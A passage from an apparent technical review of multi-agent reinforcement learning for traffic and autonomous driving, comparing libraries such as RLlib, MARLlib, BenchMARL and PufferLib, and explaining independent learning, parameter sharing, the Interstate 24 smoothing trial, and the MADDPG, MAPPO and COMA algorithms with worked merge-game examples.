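A *mapping function* then assigns the N agents to M policies, where M is at most N. Assigning every car to the same policy gives parameter sharing, while giving each car its own policy gives independent learning. In an example from Ray, all traffic lights share one policy, and each car is randomly assigned either a short-sighted or a far-sighted policy. The short-sighted policy has a discount factor of 0.85, so a reward ten steps away keeps only a fifth of its weight, compared with nine tenths at 0.99.

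A researcher can also exclude some policies from training, so that a learning car drives among cars whose behaviour is fixed. Ray's *Examples* includes a version of self-play in which agents play against frozen earlier copies of themselves and against others that are still learning. The Social Agent Zoo in SMARTS also requires some policies to stay fixed, and RLlib can do this without a special algorithm.

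*Grouping* instead treats several agents as one. The group's observation and action are tuples with one entry per member. If the group has a single policy, one network chooses the actions of all its members, which amounts to a central controller for, say, a platoon of trucks. RLlib sums the members' rewards and also keeps the individual rewards for inspection.

### Algorithms that RLlib has dropped

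RLlib now supports multi-agent data well, but it has fewer multi-agent algorithms than it used to. The multi-agent section of an older documentation page, Ray's *RLlib Algorithms*, listed QMIX, which combines the agents' value estimates into one for the team; MADDPG, which gives each agent a critic with information about all the others; and centralised critics in general. The current list, Ray's *Algorithms*, does not include QMIX, MADDPG or MAPPO (PPO with a centralised critic). It contains PPO, its asynchronous variant APPO, IMPALA, DQN, SAC, DreamerV3 and four methods that learn from recorded data.

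RLlib dropped QMIX because its developers rewrote the library. They moved QMIX and some other algorithms into a side package called `rllib_contrib`. In November 2024, *Remove `rllib_contrib`* (sven1977, 2024) proposed deleting that package and advised users to stay on an older release or rewrite the algorithm they needed for the new code. On Ray's forum, ardian-selmonaj had asked in *Incorporating QMIX and VDN?* whether QMIX and a related method, VDN, would return. A reply explained that the developers had retired these algorithms for good because they all used the old code. Versions of Ray before 2.37.0 should still run them.

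The documentation is partly out of date. It still describes grouping as necessary for algorithms such as QMIX, and the examples still include the two-step game from the QMIX paper, but the library no longer includes QMIX. The community's examples for the CARLA driving simulator and for mixed human and automated traffic also use the old code.

RLlib's examples folder contained a file for a centralised critic, but running it only produced an error message. In September 2025 a volunteer, MatthewCWeston (2025), tried to bring the centralised critic back by submitting a working MAPPO in *Working implementation of pettingzoo_shared_value_function.py*. One reviewer estimated that 60–70% of its code overlapped with RLlib's PPO and asked whether it could build on PPO's settings. MatthewCWeston had tried this and found that it saved no space, because every method had to avoid something that the PPO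 version did. Another user wrote that many people needed such an example as a guide.

The shared critic submitted to Ray was still under review in early 2026, and Ray's list of examples does not include one. Its contributor reported on Ray's forum that it beat both independent learning and full parameter sharing. The comparison used three training runs on Waterworld, a small pursuit game, so it shows that the code works but is weak evidence about traffic.

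RLlib is also slower with multi-agent environments than with single-agent ones. One process can gather experience from many copies of a single-agent environment at once, but RLlib does not yet support this for multi-agent environments, so simulating more junctions in parallel takes more processes. For scale, the Ray team reports about 30,000 transitions per second for IMPALA on the video game Pong, with two GPUs and 128 CPU workers.

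### Libraries written for many learners

MARLlib adds multi-agent algorithms to RLlib. MARLlib's *Proximal Policy Optimization Family* explains that its independent PPO is RLlib's ordinary PPO with some changes to the update step. Its MAPPO adds a centralised critic. MARLlib also includes QMIX and MADDPG. One setting determines whether all agents share a network, each team shares one, or every agent has its own, so a researcher can compare these options without changing the algorithm. Its environments include the driving simulator MetaDrive.

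MARLlib would be the obvious answer to the 2020 complaint if it had kept up with RLlib. The latest news item on its front page dates from November 2023, before the Ray team retired the old RLlib code, so new users also have to install an old version of Ray.

BenchMARL is built on TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library. It includes MAPPO, MADDPG and QMIX alongside independent versions of the same kinds of algorithm, so it is well suited to testing whether a centralised critic helps. Researchers can also use a graph neural network as the policy, which lets cars pass information to their neighbours. Training still takes place centrally even when the cars communicate.

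In a library with the right data structures, such as TorchRL, MAPPO differs little from PPO. PyTorch's *MAPPOLoss* describes the loss as a thin specialisation of the clipped PPO objective with a different advantage estimator. When a team has one reward and one end flag, the estimator copies them to every agent, which suits a team that starts and finishes together. Cars leave a junction one by one, so a traffic simulator would have to supply a separate flag for each car. Otherwise, the copying would reproduce the false "done" from which car B learned not to wait.

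JaxMARL and Mava both use JAX, a numerical library from Google that compiles Python functions to run on GPUs. Most older environments run on the CPU, and the program spends much of its time moving data between the CPU and the GPU. JaxMARL runs the environments on the GPU as well. The JaxMARL paper reports that a single training run is about 14 times faster than with earlier software. It also reports a speed-up of up to 12,500 times when one GPU carries out many training runs at once. This helps researchers who need to repeat an experiment with many random seeds, but it does not speed up the training of a single policy by that much.

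JaxMARL covers independent PPO, MAPPO, VDN and QMIX, and its environments are mostly games and robot tasks. InstaDeep's Mava has a similar range and adds fully centralised methods, in which one sequence model chooses each agent's action in turn. JAX is fast because it compiles programs for arrays of a fixed size. If the number of cars at a junction changes, the arrays must therefore be large enough for the most cars that can occur, with a mask to mark the slots in use.

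### PufferLib and the return to one learner

PufferLib makes a multi-agent environment look like a batch of single-agent ones, so that ordinary PPO can train on it, instead of adding multi-agent algorithms. The Stable-Baselines3 wrappers use the same idea, but PufferLib is built around it.

PufferLib flattens each agent's observation into a row of numbers and puts the agents in a fixed order. If there are fewer agents than the maximum, it fills the remaining rows and marks them so that training can skip them. One simulation with 50 cars then produces a block of data with the same shape as 50 simulations with one car each. The policy network restores the observation's structure when needed.

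The simplicity helps with speed. PufferLib's own environments are written in C and put their results directly into memory that the training program reads. For version 2.0, its main developer, Joseph Suarez, reported training at about a million steps per second. At that rate a billion steps take 17 minutes, compared with more than nine hours at the 30,000 steps per second that Ray reported for Pong. These figures don't compare the libraries fairly, because Pong supplies images and PufferLib's own games supply short lists of numbers. Driving research can often use short lists too, as does PufferDrive, a driving simulator built on PufferLib.

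A centralised critic does not fit naturally into this design. It uses information about all the cars at a junction, so it needs a record of which cars were there together. Once every car is a separate row, the learning code no longer needs to keep that record.

### Whether the complaint of 2020 still holds

The table compares the libraries as they come, without code that a user might add.

| Library | Paradigms | Changing number of cars | Networked agents |
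|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 with SuperSuit | One shared network | Blank rows up to a fixed maximum | None |
| RLlib | Independent learning, parameter sharing, one controller per group | Yes, with names declared in advance | None |
| PettingZoo | None (interface only) | Yes | None |
| MARLlib | Independent learning, parameter sharing, CTDE | Fixed maximum for centralised critics | None |
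| BenchMARL | Independent learning, parameter sharing, CTDE | Groups of fixed size | Messages between neighbours, but central training |
| JaxMARL | Independent learning, parameter sharing, CTDE | Fixed arrays with masks | None |
| Mava | Independent learning, parameter sharing, CTDE, fully centralised | Fixed arrays with masks | None |
| PufferLib | One shared network | Filled rows up to a fixed maximum | None |

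The complaint is a more accurate criticism of RLlib's algorithms now than when Zhou and colleagues made it. At that time, RLlib could run five of their 19 algorithms without new code. It no longer includes two of these, MADDPG and the version with a centralised critic. Users can still run independent Q-learning and independent actor-critic by mapping each car to its own DQN or PPO policy. The plain policy gradient remains only as an example script.

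This criticism of the field no longer holds for CTDE. Several libraries include MAPPO and QMIX, and a researcher can compare them with independent learning by changing a setting. But none of these libraries includes an algorithm for networked agents, in which cars learn by exchanging estimates with their neighbours, so anyone who wants to test one on traffic still has to write it, as Zhou and colleagues did.

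RLlib can track each car from its arrival to its departure but has no centralised critic. The libraries with centralised critics mostly assume a team of fixed size, and the VDN and QMIX algorithms also assume a shared reward, which cars with different owners do not have. A researcher who wants a centralised critic for a junction where cars come and go must either write one for RLlib or add masks and separate end flags to one of the other libraries.

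## Independent learning and shared parameters

A library without a centralised critic can still train all the cars at a junction through *independent learning*. Each car runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards, and treats the other cars as part of the environment. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta et al., 2020) describes this as splitting one problem with n agents into n single-agent problems.

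In most driving research, only one car learns, and the surrounding vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights are treated as part of its environment, as Li, Jin and colleagues note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, defend this single-agent view because it matches what a real car can know. A car on the road has no access to other drivers' intentions or planned manoeuvres and has to infer them from how the vehicles move. That is a good argument about driving, but it leaves open what happens during training if other road users are learning too.

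### The merge as a moving target

In the merge game, the leader gets a reward of 4 and the follower gets 2. Both cars get 0 in a standstill and −10 in a crash. If the other car goes with probability q, the expected reward is 4 − 14q for going and 2q for yielding, so going is better when q is below 1/4 and yielding is better when q is above 1/4.

| Chance that the other car goes | Value of Go | Value of Yield | Better action |
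|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 0.2 | Go |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 40% | −1.6 | 0.8 | Yield |

Suppose both cars start out going 10% of the time. Each car's own records show that going earns more reward, so each learns to go more often. But both are learning at the same time, so each car's records reflect how the other used to behave.

Under a simple learning rule, each car changes its probability of going after each batch by a step size times the difference between the two values, which is 4 − 16q. With a step size of 0.15, both cars move from 10% to 46%. Going is then a bad choice, so both drop to 0%. Going is a very good choice against a neighbour that never goes, so both jump to 60%, then fall back to 0%, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. Each update is a sensible reply to the other car's previous policy, but that policy keeps changing, which makes the problem non-stationary.

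A smaller step size stops the swings. At 0.05, the cars move from 10% to 22%, then to 24.4%, and settle at 25%. This is the mixed equilibrium, which gives each car only 0.5, compared with an average of 3 when they coordinate.

The cars do much better if they start out slightly different. If car A starts by going 30% of the time and car B 20%, again with a step size of 0.05, B learns to yield more because A goes too often. That raises A's expected reward for going.

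| Update | A goes | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 34% | 16% |
| 2 | 41% | 9% |
| 3 | 54% | 0% |

A few updates later, A always goes and earns 4, while B always yields and earns 2. The moving target helped here, because each car's adaptation to the other broke the tie.

This arrangement is specific to the pair that learned it. If many such pairs are trained separately and cars from different pairs then meet on the road, half of the cars always go and half always yield. A quarter of the meetings are crashes, a quarter are standstills, and the average payoff is −1 per car, which is worse than the mixed equilibrium.

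### Lapsed guarantees and stale samples

The standard proofs that single-agent methods converge assume a fixed environment, where each new sample is further evidence about the same unknown quantity and the average over many samples approaches its true value. When the neighbours are learning too, that quantity changes as they learn, so the proofs no longer guarantee convergence. Learning can still succeed, as the runs with small steps show.

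Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that an independent learner also can't always distinguish randomness in the environment from a neighbour's exploration. It should avoid an action that often fails by chance, but avoiding one that fails only because the neighbour is still exploring may be a mistake.

Suppose two cars in a double merge need to trade places. Each receives a reward of 5 if both cross, a car that crosses alone receives −6, and a car that stays in its lane and takes the wrong exit receives 1. If the neighbour crosses with probability r, the expected reward for crossing is 11r − 6, which exceeds the reward for staying only when r is above 7/11, or about 64%. An untrained neighbour crosses perhaps half the time, so crossing averages −0.5 and both cars learn to stay in their lanes without discovering that trading places would give each of them five times the reward. Researchers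 call this *relative overgeneralisation*.

Reusing old data makes the problem worse. Many algorithms, including DQN (the neural-network version of Q-learning), store past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on it repeatedly. This is sound with one learner. If braking on a wet road led to a skid last week, it still does, however much the car's policy has changed. But a record of a merge becomes outdated when the neighbouring car's policy changes, because the outcome depended on how that car drove at the time.

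Suppose 80% of the merges in car A's buffer come from a period when car B went 10% of the time, and the other 20% are recent, with B going 60% of the time. Across the whole buffer B goes 20% of the time, so going appears to be worth 1.2 to A and yielding 0.4. Against B's current driving, going is worth −4.4 and yielding 1.2. A would therefore learn to go even though B now usually goes too, and the two would often collide.

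PPO avoids most of this because it discards each batch after a few passes, so its data can be one update out of date but not thousands.

### Independent PPO on StarCraft

The 2020 StarCraft result was surprising given these weaknesses. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one soldier and sees only what is near it, and the team shares one reward. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained teams on 16 of these battles against the game's built-in opponent at its hardest setting. Each agent learned with PPO, using a critic that received only that agent's observations.

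After 10 million steps, this independent PPO won 80% of test games on one hard map, while MAPPO, whose critic has access to the full state of the battle, won none. On two other hard maps, independent PPO won 60% to MAPPO's 9% and 90% to MAPPO's 80%. Both methods won practically every game on two easy maps. Independent PPO also outperformed QMIX on the three hard maps and was generally better and more stable than independent Q-learning.

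The MAPPO figures came from another team's paper, so differences in code could have produced part of the gap. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues checked this by giving the critic in their own code the full state, and performance was substantially worse on a selection of hard maps. They also tuned some settings for each map. The result is strong evidence that independent learning can work, but weaker evidence that a critic with less information is better.

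To find out why it worked, they removed parts of the algorithm. When neither the policy nor the critic was clipped, performance was poor on all six maps in this test. Policy clipping was essential, while clipping the critic's updates helped only on some maps. Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version did not restore performance. The unclipped version also learned from fresh data, which suggests that fresh data is not the whole explanation.

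Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping suppresses the occasional catastrophic update, so each agent's environment changes more gradually. The merge game is consistent with this. When two cars each go 10% of the time and yield 90%, PPO's objective gives neither a reason to reduce its yielding by more than a fifth in one update, which means yielding at least 72% of the time and going at most 28%. With the large step size, they jumped to going 46% of the time. Lowering the learning rate is cruder because it shrinks useful updates along with harmful ones.

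The protection weakens as the number of cars grows, because small changes to each car's policy can combine into a large change in their joint behaviour. If twelve cars at a busy junction each make their own action 20% more likely, the probability of their joint action rises nearly ninefold.

Independent PPO can also suffer from relative overgeneralisation, as it did on Stag Hunt, a game that punishes an agent for attempting a joint action alone. Several methods that combine the agents' value estimates failed there in the same way. The problem didn't seem to arise in the StarCraft battles. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest this may be because agents in a battle act many times in succession, which turns one hard simultaneous choice into a series of easier ones. The same is true of cars that can edge forward and watch each other, but cars with different owners don't share a single reward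 as a StarCraft team does.

### One network for all the cars

The "independent" agents on StarCraft all used the same network weights. In this arrangement, called *parameter sharing*, one network supplies the policy for every agent and learns from the experience of all of them. A program can combine parameter sharing with independent learning because independent learning concerns what each agent's learning takes into account, not whether each agent has its own network.

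Sharing parameters is also different from putting one controller in charge. Suppose a junction holds twelve cars, each with four possible actions.

| | Separate networks | Shared parameters | Central controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Input for a decision | One car's observation | One car's observation | All 12 observations |
| Choice | 4 actions | 4 actions | 4¹² ≈ 16.8 million joint actions |
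| Training data | That car's experience | Every car's experience | The experience of the whole junction |
| On the road | Each car acts alone | Each car acts alone, with a copy of the network | All cars depend on a link to the controller |

With shared parameters, the program runs the same small network twelve times, once per car, and no car's output depends on what another car observes. A central controller could coordinate the cars directly, but the number of joint actions quadruples with each extra car unless its designers split the choice into parts. Li and colleagues add that a central controller needs real-time communication and shared control, which are hard to arrange on real roads.

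The main advantage of sharing parameters is that the network gets more training data. Each simulated second at the junction gives it twelve cars' worth of experience, whereas separate networks would each get one car's. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a 1993 comparison by Ming Tan, which found that sharing policies or experience generally helped, but that extra sensory information could interfere with learning.

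With shared parameters, each car trains among copies of its own current policy. This is self-play, which Gigaflow later took to a very large scale with a single shared network. The environment is still non-stationary, because each update to the network changes every neighbour in the same direction. All copies follow the same learned conventions, which prevents crashes between cars with different habits of going or yielding, but nothing ensures that human drivers follow those conventions.

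### Two identical cars and one gap

Two cars at the merge may share one policy and receive exactly the same observation. If the policy is deterministic, meaning that it always picks the same action for the same input, both cars must act alike. Either both go and crash, or both yield. If both yield, nothing changes, so their next observations are identical too and they wait forever.

Training doesn't remove the problem. Separate networks reached a good outcome because a small difference between A and B grew with every update. Under a shared policy that difference is always zero, so the cars settle on going with probability 1/4, for an expected reward of 0.5 each. Giving both cars the average of their rewards hardly helps, since the best they can then do is go with probability 3/16, for 0.56 each. Researchers also often make the policy always take its most probable action after training. Here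 that is Yield, so cars that sometimes got through in training never do.

Something has to differ between the cars, and the simplest candidate is what they observe. Real cars are almost never in the same situation. One is half a metre ahead, or is moving faster, or has its neighbour on the left while the other has it on the right. A shared network can learn that the car in front goes, and the pair then earns the full average of 3. This is why sharing works far better in traffic than the matrix suggests. The rule fails when the difference is smaller than the sensor error, because both cars may then judge themselves to be ahead.

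A designer can also add a label to each observation, such as the car's number, so that the network can learn that the car with the lower number goes first. This works well in a simulator, but on a public road both drivers would have to know both numbers.

Randomness works without any label, but it adds delay or risk. Suppose two waiting cars each start with probability p every tenth of a second, and a simultaneous start is a crash. The encounter then ends in a crash with probability p/(2 − p). At p = 25%, that is one encounter in seven. At p = 1%, it is one in 200, but the cars wait about five seconds on average. Cars that can edge forward and pull back have a better option, because one small random movement makes their observations different, and a rule such as "the car in front goes" can then decide the order.

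A memory of past observations does not help by itself, as two cars with identical histories are still identical.

### A hundred cars on a Tennessee motorway

The largest road test of a driving policy of this kind avoided the tie. In November 2022, researchers ran 100 Nissan Rogues with a learned speed controller on Interstate 24 near Nashville to smooth stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic halts and restarts for no apparent reason. A car that leaves a larger gap and brakes gently can absorb part of a wave for everyone behind it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé et al., 2024) describes how the researchers trained the controller and what it did.

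They trained with single-agent PPO in a one-lane simulator. The front vehicle replayed a drive recorded on the same motorway, followed by the learning car and then 24 simulated human drivers. The simulated drivers used the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a driver's acceleration from their speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. Its settings let traffic waves grow. Because only one car was learning, its environment stayed fixed.

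The reward took several attempts to design. The first version counted the learning car's own fuel use and acceleration, and the simulated cars opened huge gaps and crashed to escape further penalties. With the second, some controllers saved fuel for themselves but not for the traffic behind. The third counted the fuel of all 25 vehicles and looked further ahead. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy across the platoon rose by 20% in simulation. Including the neighbouring cars in the reward led the learning car to save fuel for them too, with no change to the learning algorithm.

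The controller on the 100 cars took as inputs the car's speed, its recent speeds and accelerations, its current cruise-control settings, and a flag for whether there was a vehicle within about 80 metres. It did not receive the distance to that vehicle, which allowed the team to use the controller on many more cars. It chose a speed setting and one of three following gaps, of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds, and the car's ordinary adaptive cruise control carried out these choices. The cars did not communicate with each other, but they received target speeds from a central server, which estimated traffic further along the road from data about three minutes old.

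Ordinary software was enough for this kind of training. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a related controller in about six hours on 90 CPUs, using the PPO implementation in Stable-Baselines3. This controller set the acceleration directly and did observe the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. In simulations of traffic with heavy stop-and-go waves, it saved more than 15% of fuel when it controlled one car in 25. Its critic received extra information from the simulator, such as the fuel used so far, which is loosely similar to using a centralised critic.

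In simulation, the version deployed on the road improved fuel economy by 9.1% on congested traffic from Interstate 24 when it controlled 4% of the vehicles. The gain was large when a traffic wave passed through, small at a bottleneck, and absent in free-flowing traffic.

The road results are harder to interpret. More than 80 cars used the controller on the Wednesday and Thursday of the test week, with server faults on both days, and all 100 used it on Friday. Cameras along 4.2 miles of road recorded about 600,000 vehicle trajectories each morning. Nobody could observe the same mornings without the controlled cars, and traffic varies too much from day to day for a simple comparison, so Jang and colleagues compared vehicles by how far they were behind the nearest controlled car.

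Vehicles close behind a controlled car varied less in speed and burned less fuel. On the Friday, Jang and colleagues measured the spread of speeds and accelerations among slower vehicles as 10.2 within 300 metres of a controlled car and 14.4 between 300 and 600 metres. Smoothing would produce this pattern, but vehicles close behind also drove more slowly on average. The fuel measure appears to be a rate over time, not distance, so slower driving could explain part of the saving. The controlled cars may also have been more common on stretches where traffic already differed.

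*Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' blog post, reports a 15–20% saving on the road around the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues give no such figure for road driving. The smoothing effect is likely real, but its size is uncertain.

A single-agent method was enough for several reasons. A car that smooths its speed mostly affects the vehicles behind it, so the next controlled car meets a gentler version of the wave it trained on and doesn't need to coordinate with the first. In simulations with several controlled cars in a row, speeds became smoother after each one. Controlled cars were also rare, supplying only about 1% of the recorded data points. They had no conflicting interests and didn't have to decide which would go first. The controller handled only speed and left the hardest safety decisions to the cruise control.

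A double merge has almost none of these features. The cars affect each other within a second or two, and the value of going depends on what the other car does at that moment. The motorway test is therefore good evidence for single-agent training where learners interact loosely, but it provides little evidence about cars competing for one gap.

Jang and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation of a Californian motorway in which the controlled cars did learn together. Each one observed only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. With 10% of vehicles controlled, average fuel use fell by 25%. The road, the waves and the share of controlled cars all differed from the Tennessee set-up, so comparing the two figures does not show whether learning together was better than learning alone.

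## Centralised training with decentralised execution

Cars competing for the same gap affect each other within a second or two, but under independent learning each car has to treat the others as part of the environment. This is unnecessary in a simulator, where the training program already has every car's observations, actions and rewards. *Centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE) uses this information during training, after which each car drives using only its own observations.

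*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) places CTDE between independent learning and fully centralised learning, in which each agent's action can depend on all agents' information during both training and execution. Amato knows of no formal definition of CTDE and applies the term to any method that uses information or coordination in training that is unavailable at execution. By that standard, parameter sharing is a mild form of CTDE. The best-known CTDE algorithms go further by learning a value function that covers several agents.

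### One controller for all cars

Fully centralised control turns a junction into a single-agent problem. One policy receives all the observations and picks all the actions, so no other learner makes the environment shift. In the merge game, the controller compares four joint actions, whose total rewards are −20 if both go, 0 if both yield and 6 if only one goes. It picks either of the two worth 6.

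When a simple controller chooses the actions of all cars jointly, the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of cars. With four actions per car, ten cars have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint actions, most of which would never occur in training. Real traffic can involve hundreds or thousands of vehicles, and Schmidt and colleagues consider such a controller impossible to train at that scale, whereas independent learners could still run.

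A controller can avoid the million outputs by splitting the decision. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) describes an earlier StarCraft controller that chose the soldiers' actions one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. Ten cars would then need ten choices among four options. In the merge game, the controller would give car A "Go" and, knowing this, give car B "Yield". CommNet, one of the central controllers in SMARTS, gives each car its own strand of a network. At every layer, a strand receives its own previous output and the sum of the other cars' messages. Each strand outputs four numbers, which makes 40 for ten cars. Both designs still need a working link between the cars on the road.

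Central control can also fail with only two agents. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, trained pairs of agents on small maze tasks with a single team reward. Their central controllers consistently did badly, and some learned to use one agent while the other stayed idle, which they call the *lazy agent* problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other's exploration mostly interferes with it and lowers the team's reward, so the controller learns to keep the second agent still. Similarly, if car A already crosses a junction reliably, every trial with car B risks a crash, so a central controller could learn to hold B at the line.

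### MADDPG: a critic for each car

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), the CTDE algorithm that did best in most of Zhou and colleagues' driving tests. A 2025 survey, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, still described it as prominent.

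Each car i has an actor μᵢ, which turns the car's own observation oᵢ into a continuous action aᵢ, such as an acceleration. It also has a critic Qᵢ, which takes in the observations and actions of all N cars and estimates the return of car i. Training repeats four steps:

1. All cars act. The program stores the observations x = (o₁, …, o_N), the actions, the rewards r₁, …, r_N and the next observations x′ in a replay buffer.
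2. For each stored record, it computes a target for car i's critic: yᵢ = rᵢ + γQᵢ′(x′, a₁′, …, a_N′). Each next action aⱼ′ comes from car j's actor. The target uses slowly changing copies of all the networks, which keeps it steady.
3. It adjusts the critic to reduce (Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N) − yᵢ)².
4. It adjusts the actor's parameters θᵢ along ∇θᵢ μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇aᵢ Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, a_N), with aᵢ set to μᵢ(oᵢ).

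Step 4 uses the slope of the critic to adjust the actor. If slightly harder braking would raise the estimated return, the actor learns to brake slightly harder when it receives that observation. After training, the developers discard the critics, and the cars run only their actors.

Because each car has its own critic, the cars can have different and even conflicting rewards. When they all share one reward, a single critic is enough, as *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes.

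Lowe and colleagues justify the design mainly as a way to deal with non-stationarity. Once the transition rule takes everyone's actions as given, it no longer depends on the other drivers' policies, so the same joint action in the same state has the same consequences throughout training.

The merge game illustrates this, although its choices are discrete. An independent critic for car A learns an average that depends on how often B goes, while a joint-action critic learns a fixed value for each combination of the cars' actions.

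| How often B goes | Independent critic: Go | Joint-action critic: Go, if B goes | Joint-action critic: Go, if B yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | −10 | 4 |
| 46% | −2.4 | −10 | 4 |
| 60% | −4.4 | −10 | 4 |

The joint-action critic can therefore learn from old records that mislead an independent learner. In the replay buffer described earlier, B's old records made going look worth 1.2 to A when it was worth −4.4. From the same data, the joint-action critic learns two values for going, −10 and 4, one for each of B's actions, and both are still correct.

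The actor can still learn the wrong action, because the formula in step 4 recomputes only car i's action and takes the other cars' actions from the buffer. Averaged over B's old behaviour, the correct values of −10 and 4 for going again come to 1.2, against 0.4 for yielding, so A learns to go. Recomputing every car's action with its current policy prevents this. The same critic then gives −4.4 for going and 1.2 for yielding.

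That repair, like step 2, needs the other cars' policies. A simulator has them for the cars it is training but not for recorded human drivers. As a substitute, Lowe and colleagues propose that each car fit its own model of every other agent to that agent's past actions.

### MAPPO: a critic on the whole scene

MAPPO keeps PPO's training loop and changes only the critic's input. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) describes it for agents that share one reward. The actor maximises the clipped objective, averaged over all steps and all cars, plus a small entropy bonus that keeps its choices somewhat random. The advantages come from a critic V(s) that receives information about the whole scene. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between V(s) and the discounted rewards that followed, with a limit on how much V(s) can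 change in one update.

Unlike MADDPG's critics, this one does not receive the cars' actions. The situation in the merge game is always the same, so the critic learns only one number, the average result under the current policies. That average is 0.44 per car when each car goes 10% of the time and −0.63 when each goes 46% of the time. The critic's estimate drifts as the policies change, just as an independent critic's would, and Lowe and colleagues' stationarity argument does not apply to it.

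A centralised critic can use information about parts of the scene that the car cannot observe. Suppose a lorry is stopped around a bend, out of the car's view. A critic that receives only the car's observation cannot predict the resulting delay, but one that also receives the lorry's position can. The advantages then contain less noise unrelated to the car's driving.

The form of that information matters a good deal, as Yu and colleagues found when they compared several inputs on StarCraft. Concatenating all the agents' observations worked badly, especially on maps with many agents, because the input grows with every agent. The game's summary of the battle did better but left out details that matter to each agent, such as which actions it can take. Combining the summary with each agent's own observation worked best.

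With such a critic, and with repeated details removed from its input, MAPPO and independent PPO had win rates within four percentage points of each other on 22 of 23 maps. The exception was a battle of 27 soldiers against 30, which MAPPO won 94% of the time and independent PPO 70%. The large gaps in favour of independent PPO that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues reported may therefore be partly due to the central critic's input.

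The benefit of a central critic was clearer in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. MAPPO's critic also received the player's own cards. With two players, MAPPO and independent PPO scored about the same (23.9 and 24.0 points), but with five players MAPPO scored 23.0 against 20.8 for independent PPO. Traffic resembles Hanabi in that a car negotiating a merge often lacks information it needs, such as which exit the other driver wants.

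Yu and colleagues also advise a clipping range below 0.2 and no more than ten passes over each batch on hard tasks, so that the agents change less between batches.

### COMA: credit by comparison

A shared reward does not show which agent earned it. If A and B crash, every car at the junction receives the same penalty, including one that was parked. Foerster and colleagues designed *counterfactual multi-agent* policy gradients, or COMA, to sort this out. COMA uses one central critic Q(s, u), where u is the joint action, and gives each agent a its own advantage:

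Aᵃ(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵃ(u′ | τᵃ) · Q(s, (u⁻ᵃ, u′))

The sum runs over the actions u′ available to agent a, u⁻ᵃ is the other agents' actual actions, and τᵃ is agent a's own history. The formula compares the team's result with the average it would have got if agent a had chosen again from its policy while the others' actions stayed the same.

In the merge game with a team reward, suppose that car A goes a quarter of the time. If B yields, the team's expected reward is 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 0 = 1.5. If B goes, it is 0.25 × (−20) + 0.75 × 6 = −0.5.

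| A and B | Team reward | Average over A's choices | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Go | −20 | −0.5 | −19.5 |
| Yield, Go | 6 | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Go, Yield | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Yield, Yield | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |

The parked car could not have changed the team reward by acting differently, so its average equals the team reward in every row. Its advantage is therefore zero, and it learns nothing from the crash.

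COMA's critic takes the other agents' actions as inputs and outputs one value for each action of the agent in question. With ten cars and four actions each, that is four outputs, whereas a critic with one output for every joint action would need about a million. The input grows only in proportion to the number of cars.

### Equal updates on average, and more noise

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) proved in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that, in theory, a central critic does not steady learning or encourage cooperation, although most researchers at the time assumed it did both. They compared a critic that receives every agent's history and action with a set of critics that each receive one agent's. If all the critics have learned correct values, the expected update to each policy is the same with either approach.

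Even with a central critic, each car's policy still acts on local information. Car A has to choose without knowing what car B is about to do, so A's learning has to average over B's possible actions somewhere. An independent critic does this inside its value estimate, whereas a central critic gives a value of −10 or 4 depending on what B did, and the averaging happens across many policy updates.

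In the merge game, the expected push towards going is 4 − 16q with either critic, where q is the probability that the other car goes. The central critic therefore fixes none of the problems from the independent case. With the larger step size, the two cars still oscillate without settling, even though the central critic has the right value for every combination of actions.

A central critic can make policy updates noisier. When B goes a quarter of the time (q = 1/4), a converged independent critic rates going at 0.5 every time. The central critic gives 4 in three cases out of four and −10 in the fourth, which also averages 0.5 but has a standard deviation of about 6. When B goes 20% of the time, going is worth 0.8 more to A than yielding, and the standard deviation is 5.6. A then needs about 200 samples of going to bring the standard error of their average down to half that difference. Lyu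 and colleagues prove that, in general, the variance of the policy update is at least as large with a central critic as with independent ones.

Lowe and colleagues analysed a game in which each agent picks one of two actions at random and the group scores only if all the actions match. Each extra agent halves the chance that an update from a single sample points in the right direction. They gave this as a reason for a better critic, but the game has only one step, so the central critic's value is just the reward and does not reduce the noise.

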